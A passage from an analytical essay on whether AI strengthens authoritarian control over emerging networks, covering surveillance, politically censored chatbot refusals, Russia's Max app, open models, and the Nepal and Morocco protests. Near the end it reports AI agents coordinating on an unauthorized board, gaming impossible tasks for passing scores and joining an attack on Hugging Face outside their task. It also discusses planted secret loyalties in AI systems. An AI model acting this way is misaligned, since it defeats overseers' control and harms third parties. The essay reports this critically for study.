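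Officials can also spoil the data. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system for hospitals to report dangerous infections directly to Beijing, so that local leaders could not conceal them. But when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system, the New York Times reported the following year. The same could happen with political monitoring, since an official whose district produces many warnings may seem to have lost control of it. The central government can use AI to read social media without going through local officials, but it still needs them to find out what a worrying message means, and they have reason to hide problems in their district.

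The simplest way to avoid AI monitoring is to leave fewer records. Pei says that a mask or a hat can defeat facial recognition and that aluminium foil will stop the police from tracking a phone. He probably underrates the technology, since Chinese firms were already selling systems for identifying masked faces in 2020. Avoiding surveillance can also attract suspicion. Human Rights Watch examined the app that officials in Xinjiang used and found that it directed them to people who had stopped using their phones or who avoided their own front door. Flagging people for not using a phone works best where nearly everyone carries one and has no reason to leave it at home. It is much less useful in a village where many old people do not own a phone.

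Monitoring can also keep a network small without detecting it, by pushing its members to organize offline. People who meet only in person, and only with others they trust, can keep going for a long time, as Japan's hidden Christians did, but they recruit slowly and can't easily coordinate with strangers in another city.

### When rulers know and do not act

The Stasi's June 1989 list was quite good, but the East German government still lost control of the country by the end of the year. In Leipzig that October, the government knew where the protesters would be and had its forces ready. Its leaders were unwilling to order an attack, and better surveillance would not have changed that.

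China's protests against COVID lockdowns in November 2022 raise a similar difficulty. Pei told Cheung that the protests surprised the leaders partly because they broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty and the Politburo was not meeting. Officials in Shanghai could see the crowds but had to wait for instructions from Beijing. In the following days, the police used phone data to trace people who had taken part. So monitoring gave no warning, but it helped to punish the protesters and stop them from gathering again. Within two weeks the government also abandoned most of its COVID restrictions, though it might have done so anyway because the virus was by then spreading so fast.

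Breaches of Iran's headscarf law are visible to anyone and take little effort to detect. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that the authorities were using drones, facial recognition and a phone app to find women who did not cover their hair. The app lets the police and approved members of the public report a car, whose owner then receives a text message threatening to impound it. Yet three months earlier the government had put a harsher headscarf law on hold, apparently for fear of new protests, and many women in Tehran continued to go bareheaded. Better detection lets officials punish every offender when there are only a few, but with millions of offenders, officials mainly learn how many people are disobeying.

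### Which networks are most exposed

The most exposed networks recruit strangers through phones and online platforms, move money electronically and coordinate across several cities. Their members leave records that AI can read, and a single arrest can lead police to most of the other members. These networks are in even more danger if they resemble something the police have dealt with before and if the rulers can easily do without them. A new Falun Gong would have all these weaknesses, and officials could follow its growth week by week.

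Small groups of relatives, neighbours or workmates are much less exposed to monitoring, because they have ordinary reasons to meet and seldom need to write anything down. A sudden crowd like the one in Leipzig is also hard to detect in advance, since there may be no organization to find. Neither can easily outflank a regime, because the small groups are isolated and the crowd has no leaders.

Detection matters least for networks that rulers already know about and need, such as the landlords of the Roman Empire or the private firms of Wenzhou. Better records might still help a ruler control these networks by showing which members he could replace or turn against one another.

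Networks whose members have no political aim are the hardest to recognize. The people who copied alphabetic scripts or formed merchant guilds were not plotting against anyone, so a government searching for plotters would have correctly cleared them all. A government could avoid this problem by treating every independent organization as a threat, as the censors did with the admirers of Chen Fei, but it would then have to do without whatever those organizations provide.

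## What happens when AI carries people's communications and does their work?

A government can make organizing harder for everyone, even if it can't tell which organizers are plotting against it. It can do this through AI mediation, which means placing AI systems between people and the information, work, money or contacts they need. Whoever controls such a system can make it refuse to help with an activity, or steer or slow that activity, without finding out who is behind it. AI may also take over much of the work of soldiers and officials, and rulers would then need fewer people who can refuse orders.

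### Where a new group would meet a control point

*The Machinery of Power* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2021) distinguishes restrictions, which make an action difficult or impossible, from incentives, which reward or punish people for it. Some restrictions depend on who you are, such as a phone that opens only for its owner's fingerprint. Others depend on what you are trying to do. For example, Facebook Messenger blocks certain links no matter who sends them.

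Suppose workers at several warehouses want to organize over unpaid wages. When they search for others with the same complaint, a search assistant could leave out a dispute at another branch. If they ask a chatbot to draft a leaflet, it might decline or produce something milder. If some of the workers speak another language, translation software could turn "strike" into "complaint" without either side noticing. Their messaging service could limit how widely they can forward messages, as WhatsApp has done since 2019 to slow the spread of rumours.

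The workers would also need money, and a payment service could decline all transfers to their strike fund. In 2022 the website GoFundMe shut down a fundraiser for truckers who were blockading central Ottawa, and refunded the donors. If the warehouse sacks the organizers, many of the employers they apply to may use the same software to screen applicants. One hidden rule in that software, such as marking down anyone who left their last job after a dispute, could then keep the organizers out of the whole trade.

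Many of these controls don't require AI. But an AI system can judge what a request is for, so rewording it is less likely to get around a restriction. It can also restrict private tasks, such as drafting a letter, that censors of published posts never dealt with. Refusals are also harder for outsiders to count than deleted posts, because usually only the user sees a refusal.

Determined people can get round most such obstacles, but Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that Chinese censorship still works largely through friction, because even small difficulties and delays put most people off. In the earlier growth-and-exposure model, friction lowers the growth rate, g. If it halves g from 0.5 to 0.25 in the model's middle case, growing to 10,000 members takes almost 28 years instead of 14. The police then have twice as long to find members, so even though they are no better at finding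 them, the chance of reaching that size falls from about 14% to about 2%.

### What language models refuse to do

China's 2023 rules on generative AI come close to treating Mann's gaps as a danger. They require a security assessment for public services with "the capacity for social mobilization" and require companies to register these services with the internet regulator before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services had been registered by November 2025.

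Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, versions of GPT and Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than the model's country of origin. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

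Pan and Xu tested DeepSeek in 2025 but the other Chinese models in 2023, so most of these rates are old. The ChatGLM version came out before the rules took effect, which fits the idea that regulation causes the refusals. But it is only one model, and they say their study cannot establish the cause.

Most of their questions were requests for information. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked for help with political activity, which is a more direct test of what a new network would face. They wrote 72 requests about lawful, peaceful politics. Some were for help organizing people, and others were only for help expressing an opinion. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request had three versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government, making 216 in all.

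They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two small models that anyone can download, one from each country. The table shows the share of English-language requests each group refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place | Organizing | Opinion only |
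|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86% | 24% | 29% | 60% | 33% |
| American | 23% | 0% | 0.3% | 15% | 0.5% |
| Small downloadable | 37% | 22% | 22% | 49% | 6% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on running a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organize people *in support of* the government. King and colleagues found that human censors also targeted organizing, but the models were less selective. They refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anybody. Yet three of the four models could tell that such requests posed no risk of mobilization, and classified about 95% of them correctly when Liu and colleagues asked.

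The American models refused almost a quarter of the requests set in China, mainly those for help organizing against the government. Their developers may want to keep users out of prison, though the study can't show this. A Chinese organizer who turned to a foreign chatbot would get more help, but might still be refused at the riskiest step.

In Chinese, the models refused outright less often and deflected more. About 23% of their political answers in Chinese were vague, were heavily qualified or directed the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Someone who gets an answer like this may not realize the model has withheld anything.

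Most users will seldom encounter any of this, so it will provoke fewer complaints than a general ban would. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) followed several models from July to September 2025 and found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on Chinese political topics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, found the same contrast in a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China.

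Russian assistants seem to rely more on filters that check an answer after the model has written it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* explains that when the authorities ban another person or organization, developers can adjust a filter quickly, while retraining a model takes longer. A writer in the Kyiv Independent recorded Yandex's assistant, Alice, correctly stating that Russian forces had committed the killings at Bucha in Ukraine, before a refusal replaced the answer seconds later.

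A filter works only while people use the company's own service. In *iva's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, iva described running GigaChat 3 independently and asking it 21 sensitive questions. When asked in Russian, it refused only three. The check was quick and informal, but it suggests that the model itself was fairly open. Restrictions that developers train into a model are harder to escape. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carried over to other models trained on its answers.

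### Russia's Max messenger

Max, a messaging app from the Russian company VK, shows how much control over people's communications a state can gain with mostly ordinary software. Russia has required sellers to install it on every new phone since September 2025 and has blocked WhatsApp and, increasingly, Telegram. NDTV's *Russia Promotes Max Messenger App As WhatsApp, Telegram Face Bans* reports that Max combines messages with payments, a digital identity card and government services. It also keeps working when the authorities shut down most of the mobile internet. Schools have moved their contact with parents onto it, so even people with no interest in politics lose something by leaving the app.

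For InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026), researchers spent nine weeks reading the Max app's traffic before it was encrypted. When they tried to send a message while running a VPN (a tool for reaching blocked websites), the app displayed a message telling them to switch it off first. The app can do this without any information about who users are or what they wanted to read. Users have to choose between blocked websites and the app they need for official business, unless they know to run the VPN on their router.

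Max also steers people toward particular channels. New users see 25 recommended channels before they search for anything, according to Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils individual users* (2026). These include state media, officials and pro-war journalists.

In practice, carrying people's messages soon merges with monitoring them. VK can read every message, transcribes voice messages on its servers, and can change what the app does for a single account without the user noticing. InterSecLab found no evidence that VK or the state had used any of this against a particular person, but VK could stop an organizer's messages from arriving by changing the settings for that one account.

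The people who would run such a system don't trust it either. EuroZprávy.cz's *Fotí obrazovku, čte zprávy... Ruská obdoba WeChatu špehuje desítky milionů uživatelů* relays a Guardian report that some people close to the Kremlin keep a separate phone for Max, Russia's equivalent of WeChat, and hold their real conversations on Telegram or Signal.

### Why competition between providers may not help

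If one company's assistant refuses to write a leaflet, a competitor's might agree. China's 611 registered AI services compete for customers, so users there can also try another one, much as Chinese entrepreneurs could look for friendlier officials in rival districts. But one regulator can close any of these services.

CNews' *Страна в едином порыве. Россияне массово создают суверенные заменители нацмессенджера «Макс»* (2026) reports that new Russian alternatives to the messenger Max keep appearing and that large companies back some of them, which may make the state less likely to block them. Users have a choice of app, but a large Russian company has a lot to lose by protecting an opposition group. Foreign ownership doesn't guarantee protection either. In August 2026 the opposition politician Boris Nadezhdin said that Telegram had suspended his group chat over "illegal" content, according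 to The Moscow Times' *Надеждин заявил, что Telegram заблокировал его чат за «незаконный» контент* (2026).

Competition helps most when the providers answer to different governments and people can switch between them without losing their contacts, their savings or access to a school.

### The argument that rulers would no longer need people

Besides standing between people and what they need, AI could do the work for which rulers have always needed other people. Mann thinks gaps persist partly because rulers depend on specialists, who gain some control over the means they work with. Three papers, none of which starts from Mann's theory, explain how AI could end this dependence.

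*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI replaces people in these roles one at a time, each replacement may be a sensible response to competition, but together the replacements remove people's influence. A state that taxes AI-run companies would need its citizens less, as some oil-rich states already do. Like the unintended effects Mann describes, this could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues think even the people nominally in charge could eventually lose control.

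*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about people who seize power on purpose. Anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could change this. A head of state could fill the army and bureaucracy with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty, and those systems might pass it on to later ones they help design. Or a small group could keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

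*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) asks how long a regime could last if it were served by AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. An institution could store its goals digitally, with enough copies to correct any errors, and have AI systems apply them to new situations. These systems wouldn't grow old. Many copies could check one another, and an earlier version could replace any that had drifted from those goals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if the institution also had no serious outside enemy, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. They don't claim that this is likely.

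Their argument is the most direct challenge to Mann's statement that power organizations "can never be entirely institutionalized". In Mann's account, specialists develop their techniques in their own directions, but an AI official that returns to its original settings would not. Citizens would still want things the regime didn't provide, and might form groups to get them. But they would have lost their means of bargaining, and might end up as powerless as Japan's hidden Christians.

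All this depends on whether AI can do the work and obeys the right person, and whether the regime can keep it running.

### Can AI do the work?

AI can already do much of the work of reading and judging text. Liu and colleagues used two AI systems to decide which of the models' answers were refusals. On a sample of 480 answers, agreement between the AI and human verdicts scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two human coders agreed with each other slightly less, at 0.89. This kind of sorting is close to a censor's daily work. AI agents can also write software for hours without help if somebody has defined the task well and can check the result.

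Even if AI can do office work, a government may still need people to guard prisons and repair power lines. Machines do far more of the fighting in Ukraine than they did a few years ago, but people still launch, repair and supply the drones. Local officials also know things that nobody has written down, such as which village feud lies behind a complaint.

But a regime might not need to replace everybody. When nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981, President Reagan sacked more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers kept about half of the scheduled flights going at first, and more soon afterwards, and the strikers' union did not survive. AI that could do half of a striking workforce's job, even badly, might let a government wait the strikers out. Attacking an unarmed crowd also takes much less skill than winning a war, so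 machines could replace riot police well before they could replace an army.

### Whom would it obey?

Obedient machines would matter more to a ruler who was willing to order an attack but unsure his men would obey. They are no use to leaders who won't give the order, like East Germany's in 1989.

Suppose such a ruler orders 100 commanders to fire on a crowd, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Now suppose he replaces them with 100 copies of one AI system that also has a 5% chance of refusing. If the copies all respond alike, there is a 95% chance that they all obey and a 5% chance that none does. The ruler can also test the order on a spare copy and retrain the system if it refuses, whereas testing his generals this way would very likely alarm them.

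Real AI systems don't follow their controllers' wishes this exactly. Chinese developers have strong reasons to please the party, yet their models refuse to help people organize in its favour. AI agents also sometimes act outside their instructions. A ruler would also have to trust whoever trained the system, since he probably couldn't detect a secret loyalty in it himself. He would therefore still depend on specialists to build and inspect the AI that was supposed to replace them.

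Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to use this period to set legal limits. AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors should check them for hidden loyalties. Several groups, including courts and legislatures, should have access to powerful systems, so that no leader can monopolize them.

Such rules could work well in a country whose courts can overrule its president. They protect much less in a fused power regime, where the party that commands the AI also writes the law and supervises the judges. Anyone with a copy of a model can also change it. Pan and Xu's tests included Llama2-uncensored, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that someone had retrained to refuse less. A government could try to remove a rule against coups in a similar way.

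Even in democracies, the rules may not reach the agencies that matter most. Sania and colleagues found that centralized AI systems under executive control often escape formal oversight, particularly in the security services and the armed forces. Where several bodies share a system, each can blame the others. Legal limits therefore seem much more useful for preventing a fused power regime than for restraining an existing one.

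### Who keeps it running?

Replacing soldiers with machines makes a ruler dependent on whoever supplies the machines. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which use equipment from a single Dutch company, ASML. Two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (Neff, 2025). A government that rents its AI from a foreign company could lose access to it overnight.

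Russia has already seen a small example of this. The Moscow Times' *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Apple removed Max from its App Store and stopped delivering the app's notifications to iPhones. Although the state could make Russian shops install Max, it had no way to make Apple, an American company, deliver the messages promptly.

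A supplier's power depends on what it supplies. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once. A chip maker can refuse to sell more chips, but those already in a data centre will keep working for years, which may be long enough to crush an uprising. China is building its own chip industry to reduce its dependence, an option that few other autocracies have. Most would have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and either choice would give a foreign government some hold over their police and army.

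Data centres also need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people still provide most of these. As AI takes over other jobs, the regime would depend on a smaller number of engineers and technicians. It could pay them well and watch them closely, but each would be harder to replace than an ordinary soldier. Roman emperors depended in a similar way on the Praetorian Guard, the few thousand soldiers who protected them. In AD 193 the Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, which changed the ruler but left the Empire much as it was. A regime that depends on a few technicians may therefore have more to fear from a coup than from a new network.

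## Could AI open new gaps?

Coins and writing helped rulers at first, and later helped people the rulers did not control. AI might follow the same course by making it easier for small groups to organize. The companies that build AI might also become powers that governments have to bargain with, and AI systems might form networks among themselves. Any of these changes could weaken a regime without making its people freer.

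### Running a model without a provider

Refusals and filters are most effective at blocking requests for help when people use AI through a company's website or app. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (the billions of numbers that training produces), so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The developer then can't read the user's requests, close their account or add new restrictions.

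The warehouse workers imagined earlier could use such a model to translate a leaflet into six languages, work out from payslips what each of them is owed, and get a rough idea of strike law. The Polish workers' committee KOR needed volunteers for tasks like these.

A secret network would be much safer if it needed fewer people. In the middle case of the growth-and-exposure model, a network had about a 14% chance of reaching 10,000 members. If AI allowed 1,000 people to do the same work, the network's chance of reaching the size it needed would be about 82%, the same as if the growth rate, g, were ten times higher.

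But members matter for more than the work they do for the network. A thousand people with good software may be able to publish as much as ten thousand without it, but they can't shut down as many shipyards. Solidarity could bargain because millions of workers might strike. People who print and carry leaflets together also learn whom they can trust, and they may learn less about one another if software does most of that work. So AI would probably help a network more while it is small than when it confronts the government.

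The police can use the same models. One officer could run dozens of fake members in online groups, and a network that recruits strangers would struggle to keep them all out.

### How far open models lag

The research organization Epoch AI combines many test results into a single measure of a model's ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

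The true lag may be longer. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber skills.

A lag of a few months hardly matters if a group is using AI to translate a leaflet, but it could matter a great deal if the group is trying to protect its phones from police who have better AI.

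Computing power is a more serious limit. Moonshot's Kimi models have about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model that size needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, while a top consumer graphics card has about 32. A group would need 16 such cards just to hold the model. The group could rent computing power instead, but the company providing it would have the group's payment details and could cut off its access.

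Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that run on a single graphics card match the leading models within a year. A group with one good gaming computer can therefore use AI about as capable as the best of the year before. But one card can serve only a handful of people, whereas a government with a data centre can run thousands of copies at once and have them read everybody's messages.

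Training a model from scratch is further out of reach. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is roughly an eleventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5, but still far more than a group of volunteers could pay for. Organizers therefore depend on companies that choose to publish their models. Many of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, and the Chinese government could order them to stop publishing, though it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

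A downloaded model may also refuse to help, as the small ones that Liu and colleagues tested often did. Most organizers couldn't retrain it themselves, so they would have to rely on a version that a stranger had altered.

### Nepal's Discord vote

The youth protests of 2025 in Nepal and Morocco show what can happen when organizing suddenly becomes easy. Young people in both countries used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Its group calls and polls work without AI, so the protests are not evidence about AI.

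In early September 2025 the Nepalese government banned most large social media platforms. Many young people were already angry about corruption and the lack of jobs. Protests began on 8 September, and police fired on the crowds. The next day protesters burned the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The Straits Times' *Nepalis mark a year since deadly protests that toppled government* (2026) puts the death toll at 76 and reports that an official inquiry found that 51 of them died of gunshot wounds.

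After the army imposed a curfew, people moved the argument about who should govern to a Discord server called Youths Against Corruption. Hami Nepal, a charity that predated the protests, ran the server. The organizers chaired marathon voice calls and drew up shortlists, according to BOOM, an Indian news site. One participant recalled that 30,000 to 35,000 people were listening and that anyone who raised a hand got a chance to speak. Polls ran alongside the discussion. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord*, more than 100,000 people joined the server, and local media broadcast the votes.

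The participants settled on Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. The president appointed her, and she was leading the country by 12 September (OPB, *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal’s 1st female prime minister in power*, 2025). The server's members could suggest a name, but putting her in office took the president and the army's commanders, who needed somebody the protesters would accept. An open chat server also could not reliably establish who was a Nepali citizen or stop people from voting twice.

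In Nepal's March 2026 election, the Rastriya Swatantra Party won 182 of the 275 seats, up from 20. Its candidate, the rapper and former Kathmandu mayor Balendra Shah, became prime minister. Sudan Gurung, the founder of Hami Nepal, entered parliament for the same party and became home minister. The party was founded in 2022, so the protesters did not have to build a new one.

Some of them soon turned against the new government. In *Why Nepal’s Gen Z is back on the streets*, the columnist Brabim Karki describes hundreds of people, many of them young, protesting outside the main government offices in July 2026. They objected partly to an eviction drive that had displaced more than 2,600 families from riverbank settlements. In September, The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal’s politics* (2026) reported that injured protesters and bereaved families complained that the government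 had not delivered the medical care and jobs it had promised.

Nepal's protests quickly brought down a government and helped replace most of the people at the top. But Nepal was already an electoral democracy, and the new leaders took office under the existing constitution, so the case is only weak evidence about what a similar crowd could do to a fused power regime.

### Why Morocco's movement faded

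The Moroccan movement GenZ 212 took its name from the country's telephone code. The deaths of eight pregnant women in a hospital in Agadir had angered its members, who contrasted the state of the hospitals with the money going into stadiums for the 2030 World Cup.

Protests began on 27 September 2025, and the movement's Discord server soon had well over 100,000 members. Three people died in clashes with the security forces.

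The government promised to spend more on health and education, but it also prosecuted many protesters. Marín (2026), in *Jóvenes marroquíes, un año entre el pulso del GENZ212 y el éxodo*, cites a Moroccan human rights association's estimate of almost 2,500 cases, with at least 662 people still in prison a year later and sentences of up to 15 years.

By then the Discord server had gone quiet. An activist quoted in allAfrica's *Maroc* (2026) said those who remained were concentrating on helping the prisoners. The movement had not produced a party, but a few former protesters stood for an existing one, the Party of Progress and Socialism, in the parliamentary election of September 2026. Africanews' *Morocco* (2026) notes that people aged 18 to 24 make up about 12% of the population but only 4% of registered voters.

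About 62% of voters stayed at home, according to Infobae's *Cuando pueda migraré* (2026), and a party from the outgoing coalition that was close to the royal palace came first. In one small sign of the protesters' influence, the Left Alliance, which had openly supported some of their demands, rose from two seats to eight out of 395, according to a voter's account in allAfrica's *Morocco's Generation of Disillusionment* (2026).

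The movements in Nepal and Morocco both used Discord and attracted enormous numbers of people, so Discord can't explain why the results differed. In Nepal the elected government collapsed within two days, and the army looked for a civilian to replace it. In Morocco the king kept control of the army and the police. Nepal's protesters also had a party ready to contest an election, while many Moroccan protesters distrusted every party.

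Easy communication let both movements grow faster than KOR or the early church did. It didn't give them an income, a way to choose leaders or a reason for members to stay once arrests began. AI could have drafted a party programme for GenZ 212 in minutes, but the group's members would still have had to agree on it.

Both movements also depended on an American company that could have closed their servers. In *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic Tyranny*, Törnberg and Uitermark argue that platforms can control people by encouraging them to organize themselves, because the platform's owner sets the rules. On this view, a network that forms on a platform may escape one power by relying on that owner.

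### Are AI companies independent powers?

The companies that make the most capable AI have a better claim to be independent of governments than a group of users does. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, point out that the best models need huge amounts of data, computing power and skilled labour, which favours the largest firms. They expect these firms to compete and cooperate with states rather than replace them, because governments want control over AI but need private companies to supply it.

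The military tends to win disputes with technology companies and their employees over military work and surveillance. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

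The most serious dispute came in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract with the US Department of Defense but would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

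Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

The US government needed advanced AI but not Anthropic in particular, which left the company in much the same position as a private firm in China. If even open models are only months behind the best closed ones, a government doesn't lose much by switching suppliers after a dispute. A company years ahead of its rivals could demand more, though the government would then have a stronger reason to take it over.

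Anthropic had two protections that Jack Ma lacked when he criticized China's financial regulators. It could ask a court to overrule the government, and it had many private customers who could keep paying it. Both protections depend more on the country's legal order than on AI. AI companies hold economic power and, through what their assistants tell people, some ideological power. But they have no armies, and governments control the land their data centres stand on.

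On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. No court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The Lombard cities' bargain with Frederick Barbarossa held because the cities had walls and an army. The White House accord also looks like a bargain, because both sides remain separate and the companies accept some duties. But the government can't sue a company for ignoring the accord, and the companies have no obvious remedy if the president changes his mind. It is too early to tell whether the accord will lead to absorption. The clearest sign of absorption would be that a company could no longer refuse one use of its AI without losing the rest of its business.

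Citizens would not necessarily benefit if the companies won. A firm that can refuse to help a government watch its people can also resist a law those people voted for. The merchants of Milan escaped an emperor's control, but within a century the Visconti family ruled the city.

### A network of AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (systems that use a language model to carry out long tasks) could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works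 for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Many of the agents had tasks that were, by mistake, impossible. They began sharing ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack grew out of this effort and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scoring worked.

The agents divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Others recruited agents that had little chance of passing and pressed these recruits to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would produce useful information for the rest. The agents developed shared signals for claiming or stopping a job, though they sometimes interfered with one another.

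Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it, even though they recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious in reasoning quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. The broad picture is probably sound because they had most of the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, but the exact percentages are less certain.

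Some of this resembles the early growth of a human network. The agents kept records that newcomers could learn from. About ten hours after the board began, its founder gave a new agent a file of its research, and that agent became the main coordinator. The network formed inside an organization that had meant to keep its members apart, and it kept growing for about three days.

The agents' network had little of the independence that a lasting network needs. It ran on computers that OpenAI owned and paid for. On 12 July many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the attack's central coordinators that investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The Christians of Rome, by contrast, managed without a bishop for more than a year. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. The behaviour therefore recurred,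 but this doesn't show that any one network lasted.

The agents' purpose is a bigger difference. Mann starts with people who want food, safety and meaning, and who go on wanting them whatever their rulers do. These agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, and without it they would have had no common aim. The incident is therefore not interstitial emergence in Mann's sense. It is closer to what the imperial officials did when they used the state's resources for purposes the emperor had not approved, although the officials, unlike the agents, could keep what they took.

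The comparison would be closer if agents ran for years, controlled money or computing power, and did work that people could not easily do without. A ruler who had replaced his officials and soldiers with AI might then find that the replacements were coordinating with one another. His subjects would have little reason to welcome this, because while they could offer a rebellious general money or support, it is hard to say what they could offer a network of AI agents, or how they would remove it from power.
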